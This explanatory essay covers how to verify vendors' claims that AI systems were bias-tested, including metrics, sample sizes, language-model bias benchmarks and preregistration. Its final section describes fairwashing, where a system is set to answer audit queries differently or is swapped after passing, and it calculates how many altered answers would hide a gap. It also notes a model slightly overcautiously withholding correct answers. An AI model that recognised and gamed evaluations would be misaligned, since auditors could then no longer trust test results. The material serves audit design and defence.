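# Evidence that an AI system was tested for harmful bias and designed to reduce it

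## What a claim of low bias asserts, and what makes evidence for it credible

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how it treats different groups of people. Employers use AI to sort job applications, lenders use it to score borrowers, and the public uses chatbots that write about all kinds of people. Bias can come from the records a system learns from, the way its designers framed the task, or the setting where a customer uses it. Developers know that buyers and regulators care about bias, and many say publicly that they tested their systems for it and built them to keep it low.

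Outsiders can rarely check a claim of low bias because the model is usually a trade secret, the test data often contain personal information, and the developer chose the tests. Job applicants, employers choosing between products, and regulators therefore have to decide how much to trust a company that benefits from being believed. Technical evidence might replace some of that trust, but which evidence would do so depends on exactly what the company claims.

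### Four claims in one sentence

A typical vendor's statement, "Our hiring tool was rigorously tested for and designed to minimise bias", contains two explicit claims and two implied ones. The explicit claims are a *testing claim*, that the tests were thorough and that the vendor fixed them in advance and reported them in full, and a *design claim*, that the developer took effective steps to make harmful bias as small as it reasonably could. The implied claims are a *result claim*, that a measured bias, on a named metric and population, is below a stated limit, and an *identity claim*, that the system the vendor tested is the one people are now dealing with. The result claim is implied because vendors don't advertise rigorous tests that their product failed, and the identity claim is implied because buyers assume the tests were of the product on sale.

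A CV-screening system reads job applications and passes some of them on to a human recruiter. Suppose 5,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the system passes on 2,500 applications from the first group (50%) and 2,000 from the second (40%). The difference between the two rates, 0.10, is the demographic parity gap. The second group's impact ratio is its rate divided by that of the more favoured group, 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

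Any one of the four claims about this system can be false while the other three are true. Suppose the vendor promised a gap of at most 0.05, but the published figure is 0.10. Suppose also that the vendor wrote its test plan beforehand, ran and published every test in it, shipped the model it had tested, and tried every reasonable way to narrow the gap. Then the claim about the result is false, but the other three are true.

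Now suppose the vendor promised a gap of at most 0.12, which 0.10 satisfies. If the vendor tested five batches of old applications and published only the best result, the testing claim is false, even if the gap across all applicants also happens to be 0.10 and the result claim is true. If the vendor tested honestly but retrained the model on newer applications a month later, the identity claim is false, because the report accurately describes a model that is no longer in use. Only the design claim is false if the vendor measured 0.10, reported it properly and shipped the same model, but never tried to reduce the gap, although another version that was equally good at picking people who do well in the job would have had a gap of 0.03.

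### What a bias claim has to name

Harmful bias is a systematic difference between groups, in a system's decisions or its output, that leaves people in one group worse off. It takes at least two forms. A system that decides, or helps decide, who gets a job or a loan can allocate those things unfairly. A system that generates text or images can demean or stereotype people without allocating anything. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) makes the same distinction, between allocative harms in decision systems and representational harms in content-generating ones. One product can pose both risks. A CV screener that also summarizes each applicant might pass equal shares of men and women but describe the men as brilliant and the women as pleasant. Comparing pass rates would not reveal the difference in descriptions.

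*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) cites a finer taxonomy, which Shelby and colleagues built from 172 research papers. One of its five categories is worse quality of service for some groups, which covers a face-recognition lock that often fails to recognise its owner.

Measurement can establish that a difference exists, but whether the difference is a harm, or a distortion at all, depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. Maghool and Ceravolo take a strong version of this view, in which bias is not an objective property of a system and has meaning only relative to goals or references. The strong version is open to doubt, since a screener that rejects every woman is biased by any reasonable reference. Even so, a vendor's claim of "low bias" has no clear meaning until the vendor names a metric, the groups, a population and a limit.

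The choice of metric matters because the same disparity can look large on one metric and small on another. If the CV screener advanced only 5% of one group and 4% of the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap in selection rates would shrink to 0.01. Researchers have proposed many other metrics, several of which conflict. The choice of groups also matters because a comparison of men with women can show no difference even when older women fare badly.

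Vendors can leave the population vague more easily than any other item, and it can change the answer completely. Suppose the 10,000 applicants are applying for two kinds of job. The system advances 60% of engineering applicants and 20% of clerical applicants, whichever group they belong to, so the gap within each kind of job is zero. But 3,750 people in the first group applied for engineering and 1,250 for clerical work, while the second group had 2,500 applicants for each. The system therefore advances 2,250 + 250 = 2,500 people from the first group and 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 from the second. When the two kinds of job are pooled, the gap is 0.10 again, and a vendor could truthfully report either number. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox, and Maghool and Ceravolo warn that the way an analyst divides the data can decide the outcome of an assessment.

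A substantive claim of low bias would read, "Among people who applied to this employer between January and June, for all posts together, the share of men passed on and the share of women passed on differ by at most 0.12." This wording would be clumsy in an advertisement, but someone could show the claim to be wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents (2026)* includes a similar exercise, in which readers rewrite a public statement about a product feature as an auditable claim and then say which evidence would change their verdict.

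### Checking a claim and exploring a system

Reuel and colleagues distinguish verification from the broader task of assessment, or evaluation. Verification checks whether a system meets a specific requirement or condition, while evaluation examines how a system performs, what it can do and how it may affect society. For example, trying to discover what data a model was trained on is assessment, while examining a model and a dataset to confirm or refute the claim that the model was trained on that dataset is verification.

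An evaluator of the CV screener might test it on applications with career breaks, foreign degrees or unusual names, and might find a harm that nobody had thought to make a claim about. This work is open-ended, whereas a verifier only has to establish whether a given claim is true and can then stop. But the verifier will miss everything outside the claim, and a vendor who wants an easy pass will write a narrow one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to be free to set the metrics and criteria themselves, rather than confirm those the company has chosen.

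Some of the four claims are better suited to verification than others. An identity claim is very well suited, because two model files are either the same or different. So is a result claim, once it names its four items. A testing claim is less suited, because a verifier can check whether the vendor set its tests in advance, but whether they were thorough is partly a matter of judgement. The design claim is the hardest to verify, because it contains the word "reasonably". A verifier can check that the developer took a particular step and that it reduced the gap, but someone still has to judge whether the step was enough.

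Reuel and colleagues also point out that proving a dataset contains nothing objectionable doesn't prove that a model was trained without objectionable data, because the developer may have used a different dataset. Even a careful bias test has the same weakness if nothing ties it to the product. Their open questions include how to verify that the version an auditor examined is the version in use.

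### Credible evidence

Credible evidence for a claim is evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives the idea a number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false)

The ratio in brackets measures how much the evidence changes the listener's odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

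The vendor promises that its system's pass rates for two groups differ by at most 0.05. That would be true if the system passed 45% of each group, and false if it passed 50% of one and 40% of the other. The vendor could issue a press release just as easily in either case, so the probability of seeing one if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false, is about 1. This quotient rises above 1 only to the extent that vendors fear punishment for false statements.

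A vendor's test of its own system can be good evidence of low bias, but it can mislead if the vendor chooses which results to publish. Suppose each test uses 200 randomly drawn applicants from each group. A system with a real gap of 0.10 will show a gap of 0.05 or less about one time in six, by chance. If the vendor runs ten such tests on fresh samples, it has a better than four in five chance of getting at least one result that low, and it can publish that result accurately while leaving out the others. An independent tester who draws one sample and reports the result whatever it is prevents this selection, and a larger sample reduces the effect of chance.

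| Evidence that the gap is at most 0.05 | Chance if the real gap is 0 | Chance if the real gap is 0.10 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Vendor's best result out of ten tests, 200 people per group | about 1 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| One independent test, 200 people per group | 0.71 | 0.17 | about 4 |
| One independent test, 5,000 people per group | about 1 | under one in a million | over a million |

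The figure of a million isn't credible, because it assumes that the tester is honest, that the sample resembles the real applicants and that the vendor handed over the real system. Suppose a vendor with a bad product has even a 5% chance of substituting a better-behaved model without being caught. A false claim then produces a pass at least 5% of the time, so the probability of a pass if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false, can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however many applicants the tester samples. Past a certain point, more test data add almost nothing, and the money is better spent on making substitution difficult.

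The table also understates how good a self-run test can be. A vendor that ran one large test and published it has the same data an independent tester would have. But an outsider can't tell this vendor from the one that ran ten small tests, so the honest vendor gets less credit than its work deserves and has its own reason to want better forms of proof.

### From 2020 to 2026

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential report on the general problem, proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood evidence and argument can raise or lower. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them kept to those principles. It complained that claims about AI development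 were often too vague to assess using public information. Of its sample promises, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" can be checked, while a promise to act in line with society's interests hardly can.

The report by Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms, sorted into institutions, software and hardware. Some are organisational, such as third-party auditing and bounties for outsiders who find bias or safety flaws. Others are technical, such as audit trails, research into the inner workings of models, secure hardware, and precise measurement of computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggested that independent auditors examine search engines and recommendation systems for harmful biases. They also suggested that audits cover how, and how extensively, a developer had tested its system, which would in effect check a claim about testing. They conceded that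 the field had no established techniques for auditing AI, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all. For broad claims, such as a company's statement that it built a system in accordance with its principles, they expected a developer to need many mechanisms together. They pointed to the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence, which the nuclear and aviation industries already used.

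Four years later, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against a vendor that had skipped all of this. IntelliVision Technologies, of San Jose, sold face-recognition software used in home security systems and smart-home touch panels. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" from late 2018 to early 2024. This promise combined a claim about results with a claim about design. The FTC alleged that the company had no testing to support the first claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of those images.

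IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, and the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and by region of birth. The claim stayed on the website for about five years despite this public evidence against it, which suggests that a vendor's statement is weak evidence unless someone checks it against independent results.

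A finite test can refute a claim of "zero" bias but never confirm it, because even 5,000 people per group leave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the gap. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, one of the five commissioners, declined to say that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. He wrote that bias might instead depend on the developers' intentions, their diligence in avoiding artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects something real in the world. But he reasoned that because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable reading a consumer might give it. Equal error rates were one such reading, and IntelliVision's software did not meet that standard. By this reasoning, a vendor that doesn't name its metric has to defend several claims instead of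 one.

The FTC's settlement with IntelliVision forbids the company to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" in hand when it makes them. The order defines this as testing that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of all such tests, the number and source of the images and of the people in them, and anything that contradicts the results. The last requirement is meant to stop a vendor from keeping only its favorable tests. The order does not require an independent tester or publication. The FTC can inspect the records, but a customer still has to trust either the company or the agency. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC announced that the commissioners approved the final order 5–0 after a comment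 period that drew no comments. In December 2024, the FTC put the maximum penalty for each breach of such an order at $51,744.

American enforcement has since changed direction. In December 2025 the FTC set aside another 2024 AI settlement, with Rytr, on the ground that a service's potential for misuse is no reason to condemn it. That reasoning does not obviously help a seller who makes unsupported statements about its own product. The agency went further in a policy it proposed on 1 July 2026. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the same provision the agency invoked against IntelliVision. Efforts to reduce bias can therefore help a developer with one audience and hurt it with another, which is a further reason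 to state exactly what it measured and what it changed.

Researchers have narrowed the 2020 programme towards auditing. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026 about the most capable AI systems, still find companies "checking their own homework". They report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that this information seldom shows the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. They also warn that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They write about safety and security, with bias at most a small part of that, but testing claims and identity claims have these same weaknesses in any field.

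Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must rely on the company's word. The first is the best of current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They judge that neither the third nor the fourth is yet technically or organisationally feasible.

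## What a bias test measures, and what makes it rigorous

In a conventional bias test, a tester runs a system on many inputs, which auditors call the audit set, and compares the results for different groups. Done well, this is strong evidence. Suppose an independent tester runs the CV screener on 10,000 applications drawn at random from those that employers received. The tester can measure the gap in pass rates to within about 0.02 without knowing how the model works. Access to the model's internals might not add much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small classifiers and found that extra data and computing power improved estimates of this gap more than access to the models' internals did.

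### Four measures of the same screener

Whether a test finds bias depends on which measure the tester calculates. The CV screener in the earlier example passes 50% of one group of 5,000 applicants and 40% of another group of the same size. Suppose 3,000 people in the first group would do the job well, but only 2,000 in the second, and in both groups the system passes 70% of the people who would do well and 20% of those who would not. It then passes 2,100 + 400 = 2,500 people in the first group and 1,400 + 600 = 2,000 in the second, which gives the same 50% and 40% pass rates.

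*Demographic parity* requires equal pass rates. With A for an applicant's group, and a bar that means "given that", the condition is

Pr(pass | A = first) = Pr(pass | A = second)

The *four-fifths rule* sets a floor for the impact ratio. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for employers, and it asks that

lower pass rate ÷ highest pass rate ≥ 0.80

*Equalised odds* compares people who are equally suited to the job. With Y = 1 for an applicant who would do it well and Y = 0 for one who would not, it requires

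Pr(pass | A = first, Y = y) = Pr(pass | A = second, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

A looser version, *equal opportunity*, makes the comparison only for Y = 1.

*Calibration* applies to systems that give scores. If a score of 0.7 is supposed to mean a 70% chance of doing well, then 70% of the people with that score should do well, whichever group they belong to:

Pr(Y = 1 | score = s, A = first) = Pr(Y = 1 | score = s, A = second) = s

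For a system that only passes or rejects people, the nearest equivalent is that, in both groups, the same share of those who pass would do well.

| Measure | First group | Second group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, limit 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | fails, gap 0.10 |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.50 | 0.40 | meets it, ratio 0.80 |
| Equalised odds | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.20 | meets it exactly |
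| Equally reliable passes | 0.84 | 0.70 | fails, difference 0.14 |

The screener just meets the four-fifths rule, but its gap is twice what a 0.05 limit allows. A more selective system can meet the gap limit but fail the four-fifths rule. For example, pass rates of 4% and 2% give a gap of 0.02 but a ratio of 0.50.

Better engineering can't remove the conflict between these measures. Call the share of a group who would do the job well its base rate, b. If a system passes a share t of the suitable applicants and a share f of the unsuitable ones, in both groups alike, then

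pass rate = t × b + f × (1 − b)

and the gap between the groups is (t − f) × (b₁ − b₂), which here is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, and a screener with t = f is no better than a lottery. The share of passes who would do well is t × b ÷ (t × b + f × (1 − b)). This is higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless f = 0. When base rates differ, then, any screener that beats a lottery but sometimes passes unsuitable people can satisfy equalised odds only by failing demographic parity and giving less reliable passes in one group.

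The choice of measure depends partly on how much one trusts the records of who did well. Maghool and Ceravolo warn that standard quality measures assume the labels in the data are correct. If managers underrated people from the second group, its 40% base rate partly reflects that error, and a system could satisfy equalised odds on those records while repeating it. Employers also rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Demographic parity is easier to check because it needs only pass rates, but it can count a real difference in qualifications as bias.

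### How many cases a test needs

A measured gap differs from the real one by chance, and the usual 95% margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people tested. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

| Test of the CV screener | People compared | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, 400 cases | 200 and 200 | 0.10 |
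| Pass rates, 10,000 cases | 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.02 |
| Equal opportunity, 400 cases | 120 and 80 suitable applicants | 0.13 |
| One subgroup of 100 against the other group | 100 and 5,000 | 0.10 |

With 400 cases, a measured gap of 0.10 is consistent with a real gap anywhere from about zero to 0.20, so the same result could come from an excellent system or a very poor one. Measuring equal opportunity takes even more cases because it uses only the suitable applicants. The last row shows that a large test can still be imprecise when one group is small. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group of 100, so the 5,000 people in the larger group hardly help.

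Small tests also make it easy to report a result that is true but misleading. A vendor that tested 200 people per group and measured a gap of 0.08 could report "no statistically significant difference", because 0.08 is within the margin of error. A rigorous test instead requires evidence that the gap is below the limit, so the system passes only if the measured gap plus the margin of error is below it. With 10,000 cases and a limit of 0.05, the measured gap would have to be about 0.03 or less.

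Some systems will have gaps too close to the limit for a test to determine whether they comply. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit that queries a system one case at a time and stops when the evidence for compliance or violation is strong enough, or when the auditor runs out of queries. On standard research datasets, audits of systems with gaps near the limit often used up the queries without a verdict, because detecting a small difference takes many cases. For example, distinguishing a real gap of 0.04 from a limit of 0.05 requires a margin of error of 0.01 or less, which takes about 19,000 people per group. A vendor that wants a cheap and convincing test should therefore build a system well inside its limit.

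### Combinations of groups

Bias against people at the intersection of two groups can cancel out when each group is measured as a whole. Suppose a screener passes 60% of younger men, 40% of older men, 40% of younger women and 60% of older women, and these four subgroups are the same size. The overall pass rate is 50% for men, women, younger people and older people, but older men and younger women pass at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the other two subgroups.

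Testing every combination of characteristics splits the sample into small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 10,000 applicants leave an average of 333 in each. Comparing one such combination with everyone else gives a margin of error of about 0.05. A tester who makes 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level also has roughly a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the comparisons are independent. Correcting for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison widens the margin to about 0.09. Even a test of 10,000 people therefore can't show that every combination meets a limit of 0.05. The tester can still list the combinations and their sizes, so that readers know which ones the test could assess.

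### Tests that continue while the system runs

An auditor monitoring a live system will want to check the results as new decisions come in each day, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for these repeated checks. If an auditor tests a fair system ten times as the data accumulate, each time at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly finding bias at least once rises from 5% to about 19%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid the problem with an imaginary sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and sets a stake before seeing each new pair of decisions, one from each group. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth grows by a fifth if the system passes only the first-group applicant, shrinks by a fifth if it passes only the second-group applicant, and otherwise stays the same. If the pass rates are equal,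 the wealth does not grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is no more than 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every pair and stop when it reaches 20. For the CV screener, with pass rates of 50% and 40%, this would typically take about 300 pairs. Their full method adjusts the stake during the audit and can also handle a model that changes along the way.

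The guarantee protects a fair vendor from a false accusation. A sceptic's failure to get rich doesn't prove that bias is low, because the sceptic may not have bet for long. A vendor that wants to prove low bias needs a bet against the hypothesis that the gap exceeds the limit. Testing is harder when an auditor picks each new input based on the failures found so far. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) handles such audits with e-values, a family of statistics that includes the sceptic's wealth, and reports that nobody had previously worked out the exact hypotheses for them.

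### Testing language models

A chatbot has no pass rate, so testers have to turn its text into something they can count. The best-known method is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of about 58,000 short questions. One describes a book club with two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old. Using both versions catches a model that always answers "unknown".

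The bias score shows whether a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. In the form that Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, use for the ambiguous questions, it is

bias = (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of the other answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model answers "unknown" to 80 questions out of 100, and 15 of its other 20 answers fit the stereotype, its score is 0.20 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. A score of zero means the answers fit the stereotype as often as they go against it, and a negative score means they go against it more often.

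Current models do very well on BBQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 100% accuracy on ambiguous questions and 89.9% on those with a clear answer, with bias scores of 0.03% and −0.91%. Three other recent Claude models scored at least 98.6% on the ambiguous questions, so those questions barely distinguish the models any more. The negative score reflects some overcaution, as the model was slightly more likely to withhold a correct answer when that answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

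Paired tests are closer to a real decision. The tester sends the same document twice and changes only a name or another sign of the person's group, so any systematic difference must come from that change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used this method with start-up pitches, varying the founder's name and university. Models from five providers decided whether to invest and how much, in 248,400 calls over 13 months. The models favoured founders from elite universities in every run. In the last round, six models each judged six pitches, and the advantage appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations after a correction for multiple comparisons. The three exceptions all came from one model.

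This is firm evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show whether the premium is harmful, since some investors would consider a founder's university relevant.

Names are also an imprecise way to test for bias. Vedula and colleagues point out that no name reliably signals age or social class, that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that one name can suggest gender, religion and region at once. A tester who finds a difference between two names may not know which of these traits caused it.

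Paired tests can miss a harm if their scoring measures the wrong thing. In *TriEval* (2026), four small models all scored 0.0% on bias across five demographic categories. But two of them, Llama 3 and Mistral, consistently described male chief executives as confident and decisive and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The automated judge missed this difference because it compared sentiment and professionalism, and both descriptions were positive and professional.

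### Models that pass open tests and fail indirect ones

A model trained to avoid offence may show less bias when a question names the groups than when it doesn't. The 2025 survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* sorts methods for detecting this hidden bias into tests of word association, generated text and decisions.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested associations and decisions. GPT-4 looked unbiased on BBQ, where it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous questions. To test its associations, they adapted a test from psychology. A model receives a shuffled list of words about, say, home and office, and must write "Julia" or "Ben" beside each. The score is the share of home words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets six of the seven home words and Ben six of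 the seven office words, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.71. An even split gives zero.

Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models and 33,600 prompts. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. The models also made decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary, and these showed weaker bias, again on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The researchers built the decisions around the same stereotypes and made them deliberately subtle, so the results show that the bias can affect choices but don't measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

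Vedula and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer models and a cleaner design. They rewrote BBQ questions, for example by replacing "the old man" with "Person A" and adding a separate sentence that mentions Person A's wrinkles. They kept only hints that people reliably connected with one group, which left 60 of 140 candidates and none for race. Eight of their 11 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

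| Model | Says "unknown" when groups are named | Says "unknown" when groups are hinted at | Bias, named | Bias, hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models, average | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When Vedula and colleagues replaced the hints with irrelevant facts, such as that Person A has a blue pen, the open-weight models went back to answering "unknown" at least 93% of the time. So the hints caused the change, not the unfamiliar format. Bias was highest for caste, at 0.60, and lowest for gender, the category researchers have studied most.

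The three closed models also guessed more often when the question only hinted at the groups, but their guesses leaned towards the stereotype slightly or not at all. The claim that current models merely hide their bias is therefore a generalisation from the open-weight ones. However, the closed models were their makers' smaller products, and Vedula and colleagues gave them only 600 questions. Anthropic's system card uses only BBQ to measure demographic bias, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would do as well when the groups are only hinted at.

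### The same model, different settings

Results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word-association test on 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130 against 0.413 for GPT-4.1, although reasoning may not explain the whole difference, since these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. Instructions also affect scores. When Vedula and colleagues told the open-weight models to be fair, their average score for hinted groups fell from 0.31 to 0.13, and adding five worked examples lowered it to 0.06. If a model was tested with reasoning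 on and careful instructions, a customer can learn little from the result about the same model without them.

Single runs can mislead too, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word-association test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. With that much variation, an average over fifty runs would have a margin of error of about 0.20.

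The type of task may matter most. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave seven models seven kinds of task about the same groups. Their score is the share of answered prompts on which a model chose the stereotype, so 0.5 means it favored neither side. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it had to allocate authority or resources between people and 0.57 when it completed sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, meaning it usually chose against the stereotype.

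Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's score on one task doesn't predict its score on another. They conclude that models resist stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in disguised ones, but their figures don't fully support this. Allocating authority or resources was among the most obvious tests, yet it produced an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for sentence completion.

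Their score also leaves out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the allocation prompts, and counting each refusal as an unbiased answer would lower its score from 1.00 to about 0.77. Either method is defensible, which is a reason to choose one before the test.

### What a testing claim needs

A developer with these options can produce a favourable report without any false numbers. The CV screener's vendor could write that the screener "meets the four-fifths rule and treats equally suited applicants equally". Both claims are true, and a larger sample would not refute them, but the vendor has left out the gap of 0.10 and the less reliable passes in the second group. Similarly, the maker of a chatbot could publish its result on plausibility questions and omit its result on allocation decisions.

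The more results a vendor can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one looks good by chance. Four measures, five ways to group applicants, three time periods and two kinds of job make 120 possible results. If each had a one in twenty chance of looking good by luck, and all were independent, at least one would look good more than 99% of the time. The real figure is lower because results that share the same data are not independent, but a vendor that looks through 120 results will usually find a favorable one to publish.

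Medicine met the same problem with drug trials, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. A bias test can work the same way. The vendor writes the plan, lodges a dated copy where it can't alter it, and only then runs the test. For the CV screener, a plan might read:

> We will run the version now on sale on every application this employer receives in April and May, and stop on 31 May. We will compare the pass rates of men and women, and of each combination of sex and age band with at least 2,000 applicants. We will say that the system meets its limit for men and women only if the whole 95% margin lies below 0.05. We will publish every comparison, including those with too small a sample.

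A plan for testing a language model would also have to specify the prompts, the instructions, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and how to treat refusals.

Nobody can prove that a vendor ran no other tests, but if tests are registered, readers can count only the registered results and ignore the rest. Rehearsing in private doesn't help a vendor much if the registered test is large and uses new applicants, because repeating a test doesn't change the real gap. But the vendor can learn from rehearsals which measure the system passes and then register that one, so somebody else should choose the measure, or the plan should include several that conflict. The register also has to keep abandoned plans public, because otherwise a vendor could file several plans and publish only the most favorable result.

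Finally, the test has to measure the harm that the claim is about. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. The guide concentrates on claims about ability, but the questions apply equally well to bias. A near-perfect BBQ score supports the claim that a model rarely jumps to stereotyped conclusions in short, explicit puzzles. It is weak evidence that a hiring tool built on the same model passes men and women at similar rates, because the tool reads whole CVs and can't answer "unknown". A high word-association score is also weak evidence that the tool passes them at different rates, since few employers ask a model to write "Julia" or "Ben" beside a list of words. For a claim about hiring, the closest match is a test on the employer's own applications, with the system configured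 as the employer uses it, provided that the system doesn't behave differently when tested.

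## How far a passed test can be trusted when the developer knows it is a test

An outside audit of a commercial system usually needs the vendor's help. The auditor gives notice, the vendor provides access, often through an interface built for the audit, and the auditor sends in test cases. A vendor that recognises those cases might answer them differently from the cases its customers send. It might also answer them honestly and switch to a different model after passing. Researchers call this fairwashing, because it makes an unfair system look fair.

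Testing more people doesn't solve this problem because the chance of undetected cheating limits how strongly a pass can support a claim, as it does with a substituted model. If one in ten vendors whose gap exceeds the limit would cheat undetected, a pass could multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/0.10 = 10.

### How few answers a vendor would have to alter

A handful of altered answers can turn a fail into a pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive the minimum from how far a single answer can move the gap. Suppose an auditor tests the CV screener on 400 applications, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves one group's pass rate by 1/200 = 0.005 and leaves the other group's rate alone, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.005. If the groups differ in size, an answer in the smaller group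 has the larger effect. The number of altered answers, m, must therefore satisfy

m ≥ (true gap − limit) × n_min

where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set, and m is rounded up to a whole number.

In a test of 400 applications split evenly between two groups, hiding an excess of 0.01 over the limit takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 altered answers. The CV screener has a gap of 0.10 against a limit of 0.05, so its vendor would have to alter ten answers, or 2.5% of the total. In a test of 10,000 applications, it would have to alter 250, which is still 2.5%. Unbalanced tests are easier to cheat, because if only 40 of the 400 applicants came from the second group, two altered answers would be enough to hide the screener's excess.

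### Check queries

An auditor can look for altered answers by planting check queries, which are cases where the auditor already knows how the system answers ordinary users. For example, an employer might have run an application through the screener last month. The auditor puts the same application into the audit set and compares the two answers. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a vendor this way as

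chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where n is the number of cases in the audit, m the number of altered answers, k the number of check queries, and q the chance that the vendor can't tell a check query from any other case. With ten altered answers out of 400 and 20 check queries that the vendor can't recognise (q = 1), the chance is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

The table applies the formula to the CV screener. The last column is still based on the assumption that one in ten vendors with a biased product would cheat.

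| Check queries among 400 cases | Chance of detecting ten altered answers | Most that a pass can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 20, with q = 0.5 | 22% | 13 |
| 20, with q = 1 | 40% | 17 |
| 91, with q = 1 | 90% | 100 |

Reliable detection requires 91 check queries, almost a quarter of the test. Such a large share would also distort the measured gap unless the auditor drew the queries at random from real applicants.

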